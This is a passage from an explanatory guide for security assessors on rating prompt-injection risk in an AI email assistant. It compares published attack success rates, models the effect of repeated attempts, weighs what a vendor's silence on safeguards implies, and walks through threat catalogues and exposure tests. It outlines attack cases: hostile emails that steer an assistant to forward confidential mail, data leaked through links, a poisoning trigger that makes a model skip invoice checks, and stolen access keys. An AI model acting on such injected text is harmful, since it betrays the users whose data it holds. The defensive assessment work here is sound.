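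The Gray Swan results are the closest to a common measure across developers. Gray Swan, a security company that runs public competitions to attack AI models, built this indirect prompt injection benchmark with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and several model developers. Anthropic ran it on competitors' models as well as its own, so its card contains figures that the competitors may not have published, such as an attack success rate of 16.5% within 15 attempts for Meta's Muse Spark. An assessor who finds nothing in one developer's card should check the others. Anthropic has an interest in publishing a table that its own model leads, but it tested its own models without additional safeguards, while the competitors' public services may have had some.

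Even here, Opus 5's 2.0% and Astra's 8.5% are not directly comparable, because OpenAI used a larger set of attacks that included a later round of the competition. OpenAI's version was probably harder, since GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 27.0% in OpenAI's card and 20.0% in Anthropic's. Opus 5's rate was a tenth of Sol's in the same card, and Astra's was just under a third. This suggests that Opus 5 was the more resistant of the two, but the comparison is rough because OpenAI tested Astra with safeguards on.

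### Why the rates differ

An attack success rate depends on whether the developer counts attempts or scenarios. In the browser test of Opus 4.8, 31.5% of attempts succeeded, but the attackers got through at least once in 81 of the 129 scenarios, or 63%. The ratio between the two rates can be much larger. Anthropic reports that 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5 in coding succeeded, but with 200 attempts at each scenario, the attacker got through at least once in 13 out of 40, or 32.5%. The share of attempts is closer to the risk from one hostile email, while the share of scenarios is closer to the risk from somebody who keeps sending them.

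The number of attempts matters for the same reason. A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol on the Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 3.1% of the time, and allowing fifteen attempts raised the rate to 20.0%. If a vendor publishes a rate without the number of attempts, readers can't tell whether it describes one attempt or many.

Results also depend heavily on the attacker. A fixed set of attacks tests whether a model resists what its developer already knows about, and Anthropic warns that this can give a false sense of security. Adaptive attackers, which change their text after each failure, also differ widely from one another. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red, its automated attacker, found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. In November 2025, Anthropic reported in its writing on Claude Opus 4.5 that human researchers consistently outperformed automated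 systems at discovering creative attacks. The two companies used different tools and tasks, so both may be right. A vendor's statement that "experts tested the product" is therefore weak evidence unless the vendor also describes who they were and how they worked.

The choice of test can reverse the ranking of models. TechRepublic reports that in OpenAI's indirect tests, the smallest GPT-5.6 model, Luna, had the lowest attack success rate at 2.94%, with Terra at 3.32% and Sol at 3.77%. Anthropic found the opposite order on the Gray Swan benchmark, where the success rates within 15 attempts were 20.0% for Sol, 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna. A vendor that chose Luna for its low price could truthfully cite OpenAI's results.

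"With safeguards" can also refer to different protections. When Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 in its Chrome extension, attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone. The original safeguards barely helped, lowering the rate to 7.6%, while improved ones lowered it to 1.4%. Anthropic has also published two figures for Opus 4.8 in the browser with safeguards, 0.5% in that model's own card and 0.08% in the Opus 5 card, where it used its strongest setting, called auto mode.

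For the email assistant, it matters most whether the developer tested a finished product or the bare model. Companies that build on a model usually reach it through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send text to the model and receive its answer. VentureBeat points out that Opus 4.8's 0.5% applies to Anthropic's own browser products, and that API access to the model doesn't include those products' safeguards. If the assistant's vendor had built on Opus 4.8, the 31.5% would have been the more relevant starting point unless the vendor had added its own safeguards, which the assessor could learn only from the vendor.

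The last thing to check is which function the vendor tested, because a model that resists attacks in one setting may fail in another. Anthropic reports that, without safeguards, attacks on Claude Mythos 5 succeeded in 0.45% of attempts in coding tests but 29.7% in browser tests. For the smaller Claude Sonnet 5, the browser figure was only 0.93%, so a buyer cannot assume that a more capable model is safer. None of these tests used an assistant that reads a whole firm's mail. Coding results are of little use for judging such an assistant. Tests of tool use and connectors probably come closest, because it receives email as the output of a tool.

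### What repeated attempts do to a rate

If each attempt at an attack succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Here 1 − p is the chance that one attempt fails, and (1 − p)^k is the chance that all k fail. An assessor can use this formula to turn a single-attempt success rate into an estimate for a persistent attacker.

Readers can check the formula against published results. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Gray Swan's results for that model at 1, 10 and 100 attempts. Newer models have replaced Opus 4.5, but few published results cover such a wide range of attempts.

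| Attempts | Published rate | Independent attempts, same odds everywhere | 63% of scenarios vulnerable, 37% immune |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | 63% |

The formula's estimate is slightly too high at ten attempts and far too high at a hundred. The most likely explanation is that 4.7% is an average over very different scenarios. In some, the attacker succeeds within a few attempts, while in others the attack fails however often it is tried. Once the attacker has succeeded in the vulnerable scenarios, further attempts are mostly against the resistant ones, so the curve flattens.

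The last column shows that a little variation among scenarios is enough to produce this effect. It is calculated as if 63% of scenarios were vulnerable, with about a 7.5% chance of success on each attempt, and the rest were immune. The average success rate for one attempt is then 63% of 7.5%, or 4.7%. After ten attempts, an attack has succeeded in 54% of the vulnerable scenarios, which is 34% of the total. After a hundred, one has succeeded in nearly all the vulnerable scenarios. Real scenarios surely do not divide so neatly into two groups, and the close match does not prove that this explains the results.

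When scenarios differ and attempts within each one are independent, applying the formula to an average success rate always overstates the average chance of a break-in. In another example, VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 through a graphical interface worked 17.8% of the time at the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200, when the formula would give practically 100%. Similar attempts may also fail together, which makes the chance of a break-in rise even more slowly as attempts are added. An attacker who learns from each failure has the opposite effect, because later attempts are more likely to work.

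An average also hides the weak scenarios. When Anthropic tested Opus 5 at operating a computer without safeguards, about 15 of 2,800 attack attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios. The formula's prediction of a 66% chance of a break-in within 200 attempts was far too high for the other 13. In the scenario that failed, about 7.5% of attempts worked. Attackers look for scenarios like this, and one who had found it would have had a better than even chance of breaking in within ten attempts.

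The earlier estimate that an attacker with a one-in-1,000 success rate has about a 63% chance over 1,000 emails should therefore be used with care, because it assumes that every email has the same chance of success. If the one in 1,000 is an average over many kinds of attack, most attackers would have less than a 63% chance, and one who had found the weak spot would have a much higher one. An assessor will learn more by asking the vendor how many scenarios failed at least once, and which functions they involved, than by calculating from the average.

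### Whether the 2026 results close the class

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that, with auto mode on, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in any of the 129 browser scenarios. It contrasts this with OpenAI's admission in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

The result is impressive, and Anthropic's method gives some reason to expect it to last. Auto mode has two layers, and an attacker has to get past both. One checks incoming material for text that looks like an injected instruction, and the other blocks potentially dangerous actions before the model carries them out. Anthropic also recorded no successful attacks on Sonnet 5 or Mythos 5 in auto mode, although 29.7% of attacks on Mythos 5 had succeeded without it. The safeguards must account for most of that improvement, which suggests that careful engineering around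 a weak model can make up for much of its weakness.

There are several reasons not to extend the result to the whole attack class. The test made only ten attempts at each of 129 scenarios, so finding no successful attacks is compatible with a low but real failure rate. In coding, where Anthropic used only the layer that inspects incoming material, attackers still succeeded in 4 of 40 scenarios with Opus 5. Neither the layer that blocks actions nor an employee's approval of outgoing messages does much against an injection that only distorts a summary. If an employee relies on the assistant to report the bank details in a supplier's email, a false summary may cost more than an unauthorized action.

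The NCSC argues that language models offer no guarantee against prompt injection, and no number of passed tests can supply one. Anthropic wrote in November 2025 that no browser agent is immune, and that even a 1% attack success rate represents meaningful risk. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes using automated attackers to find exploits against its browser agent so that the company can patch them before anyone else uses them. This makes sense when a developer expects a weakness to keep appearing in new forms.

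The 2026 results are evidence that products built on language models vary widely in how exposed they are to attack. Among the models in Anthropic's Gray Swan comparison, the chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts ranged from 2.0% for Opus 5 to 43.9% for GPT-5.6 Luna. A vendor choosing a model in the summer of 2026 could have picked either one, and its choice of safeguards could have changed the product's exposure further. The zero result from Anthropic's browser test would apply to the email assistant only if its vendor had built comparable safeguards around the model and tested them on email.

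## What a vendor's silence shows

Suppose the assessor has searched everything in the vendor's documentation, from the administrator guide to the reporting policy, and found nothing on prompt injection. How much this silence shows depends on why the vendor wrote nothing and on how often vendors with good defences also write nothing.

Vendors are often silent about safety and testing. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 widely used AI agents as they stood at the end of 2025, using public information and correspondence with the developers. They looked for 45 pieces of information about each agent and found nothing for 227 of the 1,350 entries (17%). For entries on safety and testing, they found nothing for 135 of 240 (56%). They found no results from internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and only seven agents had documented defences against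 prompt injection.

Business products did worst, with 66% of their safety entries empty, compared with 44% for chat assistants. Vendors of business products mostly treated safety as compliance and data security. The email assistant's vendor, whose documents cover encryption, access control and audits, is therefore fairly typical.

### Why a vendor might say nothing

There are at least six possible reasons, and each might leave some trace in the documents or the product.

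| Reason for the silence | Trace it might leave |
|---|---|
| The vendor never considered the attack | The documents treat the assistant like any other software. The penetration test covered only the website. The reporting policy does not mention AI, although that is common. |
| It considered the attack but has not tested for it | The reporting policy excludes prompt injection, or the product has a setting that keeps outside email away from the assistant. No document mentions a test. |
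| It tested and withheld a bad result | A test summary lists the assistant in its scope but gives no result for it. Release notes show a sudden restriction on what the assistant can do. |
| It relies on its model supplier | The list of subprocessors names a model developer, and the vendor's security page links to that developer's safety material. |
| It has defences that it keeps quiet | Users see notices that the assistant has blocked suspicious content. The vendor offers further documents under a confidentiality agreement. |
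| It thinks the attack does not apply | The documents describe everything the assistant reads as trusted company data, or make customers responsible for it. |

Few of these traces show whether a vendor tested its product against a given attack. PacketLabs ran a penetration test on HubSpot's Breeze agents, one of the products in the index, but Staufer and colleagues found no published method or results, so a customer cannot tell whether the testers tried prompt injection. Perplexity had published research on reducing prompt injection but no safety evaluation of Comet, its AI browser. The company had considered the attack, but may or may not have tested Comet against it.

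Relying on a supplier is probably a common reason, since nearly all the agents in the index run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. It's a poor reason, because the supplier has not tested the vendor's product.

Some vendors know of a weakness and don't disclose it. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* describes how the researcher Aonan Guan used prompt injection to take over three AI tools for software developers and steal access keys. All three companies paid him for his reports, but none published an advisory or a CVE entry, so customers with older versions may never learn that they are at risk. Anthropic revised a section on security considerations in its documentation, but an assessor could notice a change like that only by comparing the page with an archived copy.

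A vendor may also believe it has nothing to disclose. An opinion piece carried by ThreatCluster complains that AI companies call flaws in their models "expected behavior" or a "by-design risk". The description is partly fair, because no patch closes the attack class. But if the behaviour is part of the design, customers are exposed to it for as long as they use the product, so they have more need of a warning.

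### Safeguards and exposure

All six reasons concern what the vendor has done about prompt injection. None of them affects whether an attacker's text can reach the model, or what the model could then read or do. That exposure depends on the product's design, so silence is evidence only about the vendor's safeguards.

Suppose the same vendor sells a second tool that only summarises text an employee pastes in. The documents for both products omit prompt injection, so the assessor might reasonably have the same low opinion of the vendor's testing of both. The email assistant is still the riskier product, because any stranger can send it text and it can read the firm's mail and send messages. The second tool can do little worse than produce a bad summary. An excellent test report for the email assistant would change only the estimate of how often attacks succeed, since strangers could still send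 it text.

*There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* (2025), a post on a security researcher's site, similarly argues that every agent's design trades power against risk, and that defenders deserve to know where a product stands on that scale. Vendors advertise what their products can read and do, so an assessor can usually work out the exposure even if the vendor says nothing about attacks, as the next section explains.

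What remains uncertain is the safeguards, and there economic theory offers an argument for reading silence very harshly.

### The unravelling argument

In 1981 two economists published versions of a result that later writers call unravelling. If sellers can truthfully disclose the quality of their products at no cost, and buyers are sceptical enough, every seller except the worst will disclose.

Five hypothetical vendors sell products with attack success rates of 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%. Each vendor knows its own rate and can prove it for free. Buyers know the five rates but not which vendor has which, and the higher they expect a product's rate to be, the less they pay for it.

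| Vendors still silent | Rate a buyer expects from a silent vendor | Vendors that gain by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 15.2% | Those with 1%, 5% and 10% |
| Those with 20% and 40% | 30% | The one with 20% |
| The one with 40% | 40% | None |

At first, buyers assume that every vendor has the average rate. The three vendors with below-average rates publish them because they can then charge more. Buyers then realise that a silent vendor's rate must be 20% or 40%, so they expect 30%. The vendor with 20% now gains by publishing too. The last vendor gains nothing by publishing, but buyers already know its rate because everyone else has published.

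*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates this with a seller of apples in closed boxes. A box can hold up to 100 apples, and the seller knows how many are inside. If he gives no number, a rational buyer concludes that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said that there were at least three. If he says "at least six", the buyer concludes that there are exactly six. Buyers treat a vague statement as they treat silence, by assuming the lowest quality consistent with it. Grossman concludes that this holds even for a monopolist, which faces no pressure from competitors' disclosures.

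*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) gives a short proof that a seller can't gain by hiding relevant data from a buyer who understands the seller's motives. Let θ be the product's quality, x the seller's data about it, and r(x) the seller's report. The seller can always reveal all its data, so it will never choose a report that leaves the buyer with a lower estimate of quality than the full data would. So E[θ | x] ≤ E[θ | r(x)] for every possible x. But a buyer who understands the seller's motives is right on average, so both sides of the inequality average to E[θ]. The two sides must therefore be equal for every x, which means the buyer's estimate is the same as it would be with the full data. Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism".

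If this described the market for AI products, the assessor could treat the silent vendor's safeguards as the worst possible and stop there.

### Conditions that fail for AI products

Unlike an apple seller who has counted his apples, a software vendor may never have measured how often prompt injection works. If the vendor reports nothing, a buyer cannot tell whether it has no result or a bad one. Milgrom's proof assumes that the buyer can check even the claim "I have reported everything I know", and he left the case where the buyer can't for later work.

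Suppose there are many vendors at each of the five rates, and half of those at each rate have never tested. The untested vendors have to stay silent, and their average rate is 15.2%. Tested vendors with rates of 20% and 40% can now hide among them. A buyer who understands this expects a rate of 19.4% from a silent vendor, so even a vendor with 20% does slightly better by staying silent, and the unravelling stops there. Silence still suggests a worse-than-average rate, but it is far from proving a rate of 40%.

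Disclosures about AI security are also hard to verify. Grossman limits his argument to statements that anyone can check, such as the weight of a diamond, and contrasts them with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. A vendor's claim to offer "enterprise-grade AI protection" is like the doctor's. Even a precise attack success rate is hard to check because, as VentureBeat found, developers have no common standard for measuring it. The theory also assumes that sellers don't lie, which requires strong laws against fraud, as *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* notes.

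Disclosure also costs money. A vendor must pay skilled testers, repeat the work when it changes the model, and perhaps have a lawyer review the result. It will do this only if enough buyers care. Many buyers have never heard of prompt injection, so a vendor loses no sales to them by not mentioning it.

Buyers also have limited time. Milgrom considers a salesman with N pieces of data and a buyer who can take in only k of them. The salesman reports the k most favourable, and the buyer assumes that each unreported item is no better than the worst reported one. This assumption is much milder than assuming the worst possible, and the model may be the closest of these to the case of the email assistant. The vendor has chosen to write about encryption, access control and audits, so its defences against prompt injection are probably no better than the weakest of these, though the model doesn't establish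 how much worse they are.

Grossman suggests that when buyers cannot check quality but can see whether a product fails, a good seller can offer a full warranty instead, and buyers should be suspicious of anything less. This doesn't transfer well to prompt injection, partly because people may not notice that an assistant has given a false summary. The chance of failure also depends partly on how the customer sets the product up, while in Grossman's model it depends only on the seller's quality. A vendor with excellent safeguards could reasonably refuse to cover a customer who had switched off approval for outgoing messages.

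### Whether readers are sceptical enough

Unravelling also depends on buyers noticing silence and drawing the right conclusion from it. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory. In each round, a sender learned a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either show it to a receiver or send nothing. Senders could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number and earned more for a closer guess, while the sender earned more for a higher one. In theory, senders should show every number except 1, and receivers should guess 1 whenever they see nothing.

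Senders showed high numbers but withheld low ones. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders had withheld, at least when they did not get repeated feedback. Suppose senders hide every 1 and 2 and show the rest. A hidden number is then 1.5 on average, but a receiver who ignores the sender's motives will guess 3, so a sender with a 2 does better by hiding it.

The senders seem to have understood this. The amount they withheld was strongly related to what they expected receivers to guess, and their expectations were accurate on average. If vendors behave similarly, credulous buyers are part of the reason so few vendors publish anything.

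A game with five numbers is much simpler than a software purchase, and a professional assessor may be warier than the players were. But the players had the advantage of knowing that the sender knew the number. Assessors also get little feedback. A firm may use an assistant for years without finding out whether its silent vendor had tested for prompt injection, because most injections that only distort an answer would go unnoticed.

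The reader's own wishes can make this worse. In *Motivated Skepticism*, Hagenbach and Saucet ran similar disclosure games and varied whether readers would like the sceptical conclusion. Readers were less sceptical when that conclusion was unwelcome. The experiment used information about the readers themselves, so applying it to purchasing is a stretch. Still, an assessor whose director has already announced the new assistant has an obvious reason to interpret the vendor's silence favourably.

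### How much silence should change an estimate

A vendor's silence should therefore count as evidence, but weaker evidence than unravelling implies. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause given the evidence, shows how much weight silence should get. The following example uses invented figures.

Before reading the documents, the assessor thinks that 30% of vendors of such products have a tested, effective defence against prompt injection. Vendors without one are silent 95% of the time, and the other 5% publish some claim to a defence anyway. If s is the share of defended vendors that are silent, the chance that a silent vendor has a defence is

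0.30 × s / (0.30 × s + 0.70 × 0.95).

The table works this out for 1,000 vendors, of which 300 have a defence and 700 do not.

| Defended vendors that document their defence | Silent vendors with a defence | Silent vendors without one | Chance that a silent vendor has a defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60 | 665 | 8% |
| 20% | 240 | 665 | 27% |

If vendors that have a defence usually document it, a vendor's silence lowers the estimated probability that it has one from 30% to about 8%, but if most of them don't, the estimate barely changes. The vendor is silent in both cases, so how much its silence shows depends on what other vendors do.

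Silence would raise the estimate above 30% only if defended vendors were silent more than 95% of the time, which is more often than undefended vendors are. In some markets the best vendors keep quiet because their reputation is enough. But then the reputation is the evidence, and the assessor should be able to say what it rests on. Without such evidence, silence about prompt injection never counts in the vendor's favour.

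It is harder to find out which row of the table is closer to the truth. In the index by Staufer and colleagues, 7 of 30 agents (23%) had documented defences, but this figure doesn't show how many defended vendors stayed silent. If 30% of vendors had an effective defence, about two-thirds of them would have to document it to produce the 23%, and a silent vendor would have a 13% chance of being defended. If 60% had one, only 36% of them would have to document it, and the chance would be 50%. Both calculations still assume that 5% of undefended vendors publish a claim.

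A firm that assesses many products can estimate s for the kind of product it buys by recording, each time a vendor turns out to have a tested defence, whether the vendor's public documents had mentioned it. A couple of dozen cases are enough for a rough estimate. Until then, the low rate of disclosure among business products suggests that silence deserves only moderate weight. An assessor who thinks the email assistant is probably undefended is relying mostly on the starting estimate of 30%, and should say where that figure came from.

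### The penalty on candour

Assessors can do damage by ignoring a vendor's silence. Suppose a competing vendor sells a similar email assistant and publishes the model disclosure set out earlier, in which attacks worked in 12.2% of scenarios within ten attempts. On the assessor's scoring sheet, the competitor gets a poor mark for known weaknesses, while the silent vendor gets a good one because the assessor knows of none. The firm buys the silent vendor's product, and the competitor's sales staff conclude that they should not publish next year.

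The same thing can happen to model developers. Anthropic's browser figure can look like a liability, as VentureBeat noted, because its competitors gave no comparable number. The unravelling argument also fails under this penalty. In the example of the five vendors, the one with a 20% rate published because buyers would have assumed a worse rate if it had stayed silent. If buyers instead assume that a silent vendor has a clean record, even the vendor with a 1% rate loses by publishing.

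Assessors can prevent this by never scoring a missing figure better than a published one without giving a reason. The silent vendor can then at best tie with its competitor on safeguards against prompt injection. VentureBeat similarly advises buyers to treat any function as untested if the vendor has published no rate for it.

An assessor may have good reasons to make an exception. The silent vendor's product may be unable to send messages or read mail from outside the firm, which lowers its exposure regardless of its safeguards. An independent tester may have published a result for it, or the deployer may have run its own test. The assessor should write the reason down so that a colleague can challenge it.

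The rule only ranks products, so even the one it ranks highest may be unsuitable. If an attack success rate of 12.2% is too high for a firm whose mailboxes hold medical records, the firm may have to reject both products, even though the competitor was honest about its own.

Vendors could also exploit the rule by publishing a flattering figure from an easy test, so a figure should earn credit only if the vendor tested the function in question and published the test method with the figure.

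The rule will sometimes be unfair to silent vendors. When half the invented vendors had never tested their products, silent products had an average attack success rate of 19.4%, so a buyer who refused to rank any of them above a product with a published rate of 40% would often be wrong. Some unfairness is worth accepting, because a silent vendor can avoid it by testing its product and publishing the result, whereas a vendor that has published a poor figure cannot take it back.

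Small vendors may not be able to afford outside testers. They can still disclose that text in an email could steer the assistant, describe their safeguards, and admit that they have not measured how well these work. The assessor should not score that admission worse than silence, since a silent vendor may also have done no testing and has told its customers less.

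## Rating the risk when the vendor gives no evidence

The firm wants a rating for the email assistant even if the vendor never writes about prompt injection. The assessor can get most of what the rating requires without the vendor's help. The assessor lists the attack classes that might affect the product, tests whether the product is exposed to each, and rates the ones the tests don't rule out.

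### Listing the attack classes

An assessor who takes the list of threats from the vendor's documents will check encryption, access control and audits, because the vendor chose to write about those. Prompt injection would never get onto the list, and nobody would notice. The list should therefore come from public catalogues.

The shortest list is OWASP's, which covers applications built on language models. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, the 2026 edition puts prompt injection first, followed by sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, which means giving an AI system more power than its task needs. The other seven include supply chain risks, data and model poisoning, and misinformation. Some of these are not attack classes. A model can produce misinformation without any attacker, and excessive agency is a design fault that makes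 attacks worse.

Earlier editions relied entirely on practitioners' judgement. The security company ReversingLabs reports that, for 2026, the project compared practitioners' votes with 7,714 incident records from public databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to sort. The comparison is a reasonable basis for choosing which attack classes to consider, but it cannot show how often any of them would affect a particular product.

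MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains a longer catalogue called ATLAS. It collects techniques for attacking AI systems from real incidents and researchers' demonstrations, and groups them by the attacker's aim at each stage. In the April 2025 version, prompt injection appears under four of these aims: getting in, staying in, gaining privileges and avoiding detection. An assessor who thinks of prompt injection only as a way in might overlook hostile text in a shared document that affects the assistant each time it reads the file.

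*SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a MITRE report that builds on ATLAS, is written for security assessors. It warns that assessors whose criteria come from traditional IT systems may miss threats specific to AI. For each threat, it lists relevant safeguards from NIST's catalogue and describes the risk likely to remain after an organisation has applied them. Its headings can be unexpected. For example, it brings up prompt attacks on language models under "insecure deserialization", an older term for loading untrusted data in a way that lets it run as code. An assessor who compares catalogues should match entries by how the attack works, because names differ between catalogues.

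For an office product, OWASP's ten entries and a quick check against ATLAS are probably enough to start with. Most entries will need only a line or two.

### The Common Criteria precedent

Product evaluators already work this way under Common Criteria, an international scheme in which laboratories evaluate the security of IT products. The scheme's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) requires evaluators to search public sources for potential vulnerabilities themselves, even at the most basic level of vulnerability analysis. They record the vulnerabilities that may apply, give reasons for excluding any others, and then try to attack the product. They also read the developer's guidance, but the developer does not decide what they look for.

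Common Criteria directs the search mainly towards sources about the specific product, which would turn up little for a new AI assistant. A test specification from the certification body CCC also requires laboratories to look for generic vulnerabilities discovered in similar products and determine whether these could apply to the one under test. An assessor who has read about EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot can likewise ask whether a single email could steer the new assistant.

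The comparison is limited because a Common Criteria laboratory always receives the product for testing, whereas the firm's assessor may have only documents and a sales demonstration. But the assessor can search public sources without access to the product or help from the vendor, and so should do it even when the vendor gives no evidence.

The list also goes out of date. *Scheme Note 22* (2020), a draft from the Swedish certification body CSEC, calls for a new search of public vulnerability databases if 30 days pass between the vulnerability assessment and the final report. That may be too strict for a firm buying office software. Still, an assessor who wrote a list in July 2026 would have used OWASP's previous edition, so the assessment should state which edition the assessor used and when.

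### Testing exposure

An attack class on the list matters only if it can reach the product and do harm there. Two versions of a simple test for exposure to prompt injection appeared in 2025.

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, asks whether a system has all three of the properties described earlier. Four months later, Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) built on this idea but widened the third property, external communication, to include making changes. An assistant that can delete files or alter records therefore has the third property even if no data ever leaves the firm. Meta's rule is that an agent should have at most two of the three properties within a session, unless a person approves its actions or some other reliable check is in place.

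The wider version is better for an assessor because an attacker who makes the assistant delete a client's file does harm without stealing anything. The table applies the wider version to the invented product.

| Question | What to check | Email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Can outside content reach the model? | Incoming email, attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents, web pages, and outside text that a colleague forwards | Yes. Anyone who knows an address at the firm can send it text. |
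| Can the model read anything sensitive? | Connected mailboxes and folders, and whether the assistant has one employee's permissions or wider ones | Yes. It reads the firm's email and documents. |
| Can it act or send data out? | Sending messages, editing or deleting files, making web requests, loading images and displaying links | Yes. It can send messages. |

The assessor can usually answer all three questions from the vendor's product pages and the administrator settings. The third, whether the assistant can send data out, is the easiest to get wrong. Willison points out that any tool that can make a web request can carry stolen data, even if it only loads an image or offers the user a link. An assistant that cannot send messages might still display a link with confidential text hidden in its address, and the text would leave the firm when an employee clicked it.

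Willison also lists more than a dozen products in which he had seen this kind of data theft since April 2023, including ChatGPT, Slack and Google Bard. Vendors promptly fixed almost all of these flaws, usually by blocking the route the data left by. The models could presumably still be misled afterwards, but the answer to the third question had changed. This is a good reason to assess exposure separately from how well the model resists attacks.

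Meta's example is an email assistant much like the invented one. A spam message causes it to collect the private contents of the inbox and forward them to the attacker. The attack fails if the assistant reads only mail from trusted senders, has no access to private data, or can send a message only after a person has checked it. If any of these is already true of the product in the configuration the firm will use, the assessor should take it into account when rating the risk.

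A "no" to one question lowers the exposure but does not remove it. Meta acknowledges that its rule does not address less serious results of prompt injection, such as false information in an answer, and that people may approve a warning without reading it. Trusted senders can also pass on untrusted text, such as when a colleague forwards an outside message.

### Ruling out a class

Exposure tests can also remove a class from the list. In training-data poisoning, which is also in the catalogues, an attacker corrupts the data from which a model learns. Kressel and colleagues describe how this can plant a hidden trigger, so that the model behaves normally until it receives a particular input and then produces the output the attacker wants. If the email assistant learned from its customers' mail, an outsider might send the firm a series of messages designed to teach the assistant that one supplier's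 invoices never need checking.

To rate poisoning, the assessor first needs to know whether the product learns from customer data. If the contract states that neither the vendor nor its model supplier trains any model on customers' email or documents, a hostile email can mislead the assistant while it is reading that email (prompt injection) but cannot change the model. The assessor can then mark poisoning through the firm's own mail as not applicable and cite the contract clause as the reason.

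NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* gives a similar example, in which an organisation can rule out the risk of SQL injection because it does not use database management systems. In both cases the reason is a fact about the system that a colleague can check, and it holds however skilled the attacker is.

The same contract clause helps with a second entry on the list. Kressel and colleagues argue that processing sensitive information cannot cause a locally run model to leak it later unless the processing changes the model. If the model does change, the organisation must treat it as sensitive. For a hosted assistant, the argument covers only the model, because the vendor may still keep copies of the text in logs.

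The assessor must not rely on the contract clause for more than it proves. The clause does not show that the developer's original training data was clean. Kressel and colleagues note that commercial language models learn from huge data sets whose contents vendors do not describe well, and the firm can do little to check them. That risk belongs under the supply chain. The clause also does not cover notes that the assistant saves between sessions. Hostile text in a saved note could affect later answers even though the model never changes, so if the product saves notes, the assessor should treat them as another route for prompt injection.

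### Likelihood, impact and uncertainty

Prompt injection remains on the list, so the assessor has to rate it. NIST divides likelihood into two estimates, which the assessor combines. One is the chance that somebody will attempt the attack within a stated period, such as a year. The other is the chance that an attempt will cause harm.

The number of attempts to attack the email assistant depends on outsiders. NIST bases this estimate on attackers' intent, capability and choice of targets, none of which depend on the vendor's documents. Impact depends on what the assistant can reach and how valuable that is, which the firm knows better than the vendor. Only the chance that an attempt works depends heavily on information that the vendor has and the firm lacks. The assessor can therefore still estimate two of the three inputs when the vendor gives no evidence.

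NIST recognises that assessors may not know whether safeguards exist or how well they work, particularly early in a system's life. It suggests expressing this uncertainty with a range of values instead of a single one, or with words instead of numbers.

Numerical ratings make it easier to compare the costs of different responses, but NIST warns that they lose much of their rigour when they conceal subjective judgements. Ratings such as "high" are easier to communicate, but experts can apply them differently unless the organisation defines each level. An assessor can use both, calculating with rough numbers to find which inputs matter and then reporting the result as a defined level with its range.

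### Giving no credit without evidence

NIST does not settle what an assessor should assume about a safeguard that may not exist. Until there is evidence for the safeguard, a sensible default is to rate the assistant using the attack success rate that would apply without it. This follows from the earlier definition of residual risk.

The evidence needed depends on the type of safeguard. David C recommends relying mainly on deterministic safeguards, which are ordinary software rules that limit what the system can do, whatever the model produces. If a setting stops the assistant from sending anything without an employee's approval, an administrator can switch it on and try it. A detector that scans incoming email is harder to credit because it will catch some attacks and miss others, and only testing can show how many. David C also tells buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop"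 prompt injection, and such a claim earns no credit by itself.

There are good arguments for this default. The vendor can end the uncertainty by producing a test result, while the firm may have no way to find out alone. Wrongly ignoring a good safeguard may add an unnecessary approval step, but relying on one that doesn't exist is worse because the firm may lose a client's confidential mail. The original safeguards in Anthropic's Chrome extension barely helped, so even a truthful statement that a product has protection would be a poor basis for a large reduction in the risk rating.

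The main objection to the default is that everything ends up rated high. An assessor who applied it to the agents in the index by Staufer and colleagues would give no credit to most of them. If every AI product a firm considers gets the same high rating, managers will soon stop paying attention to it. The firm may also reject a useful product whose vendor had good defences but never described them.

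The default applies only to safeguards. This objection would be decisive if the default covered the whole rating, but exposure and impact still differ from product to product. The tool that only summarises pasted text would still get a low rating. If several of a firm's products are still rated high, they may all deserve it. An organisation that connects five unproven assistants to its entire mail system has five serious risks, and adjusting the scale so that some of them look moderate would not reduce them.

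A second objection is that some silent vendors do have a defence, so assuming that none does will make the estimate too high on average. This is true, and an assessor who wanted the best forecast would weight the two possibilities. But a rating is meant to show what risk the firm would be accepting on the evidence it has. Giving partial credit would also require guessing how many silent vendors have a defence. The worked example shows that this guess may make less difference than one might expect.

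### A worked rating

The scenario is a hostile email that makes the assistant send a client's confidential documents to an outsider. All the inputs are invented. The firm's assistant reads 20 hostile messages a year, and a successful attack costs $200,000 in legal fees, notifications and lost business. The assessor doesn't know how often an attempt would work, so she tries rates of 0.5%, 5% and 30%. These roughly span Anthropic's browser results for Opus 4.8, with and without safeguards.

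If each of the 20 messages independently has a 0.5% chance of working, the formula for repeated attempts gives about a 10% chance of at least one success in the year. The expected loss is this chance multiplied by $200,000. The last column shows the expected loss if the assistant cannot send anything out and a successful attack costs only $20,000.

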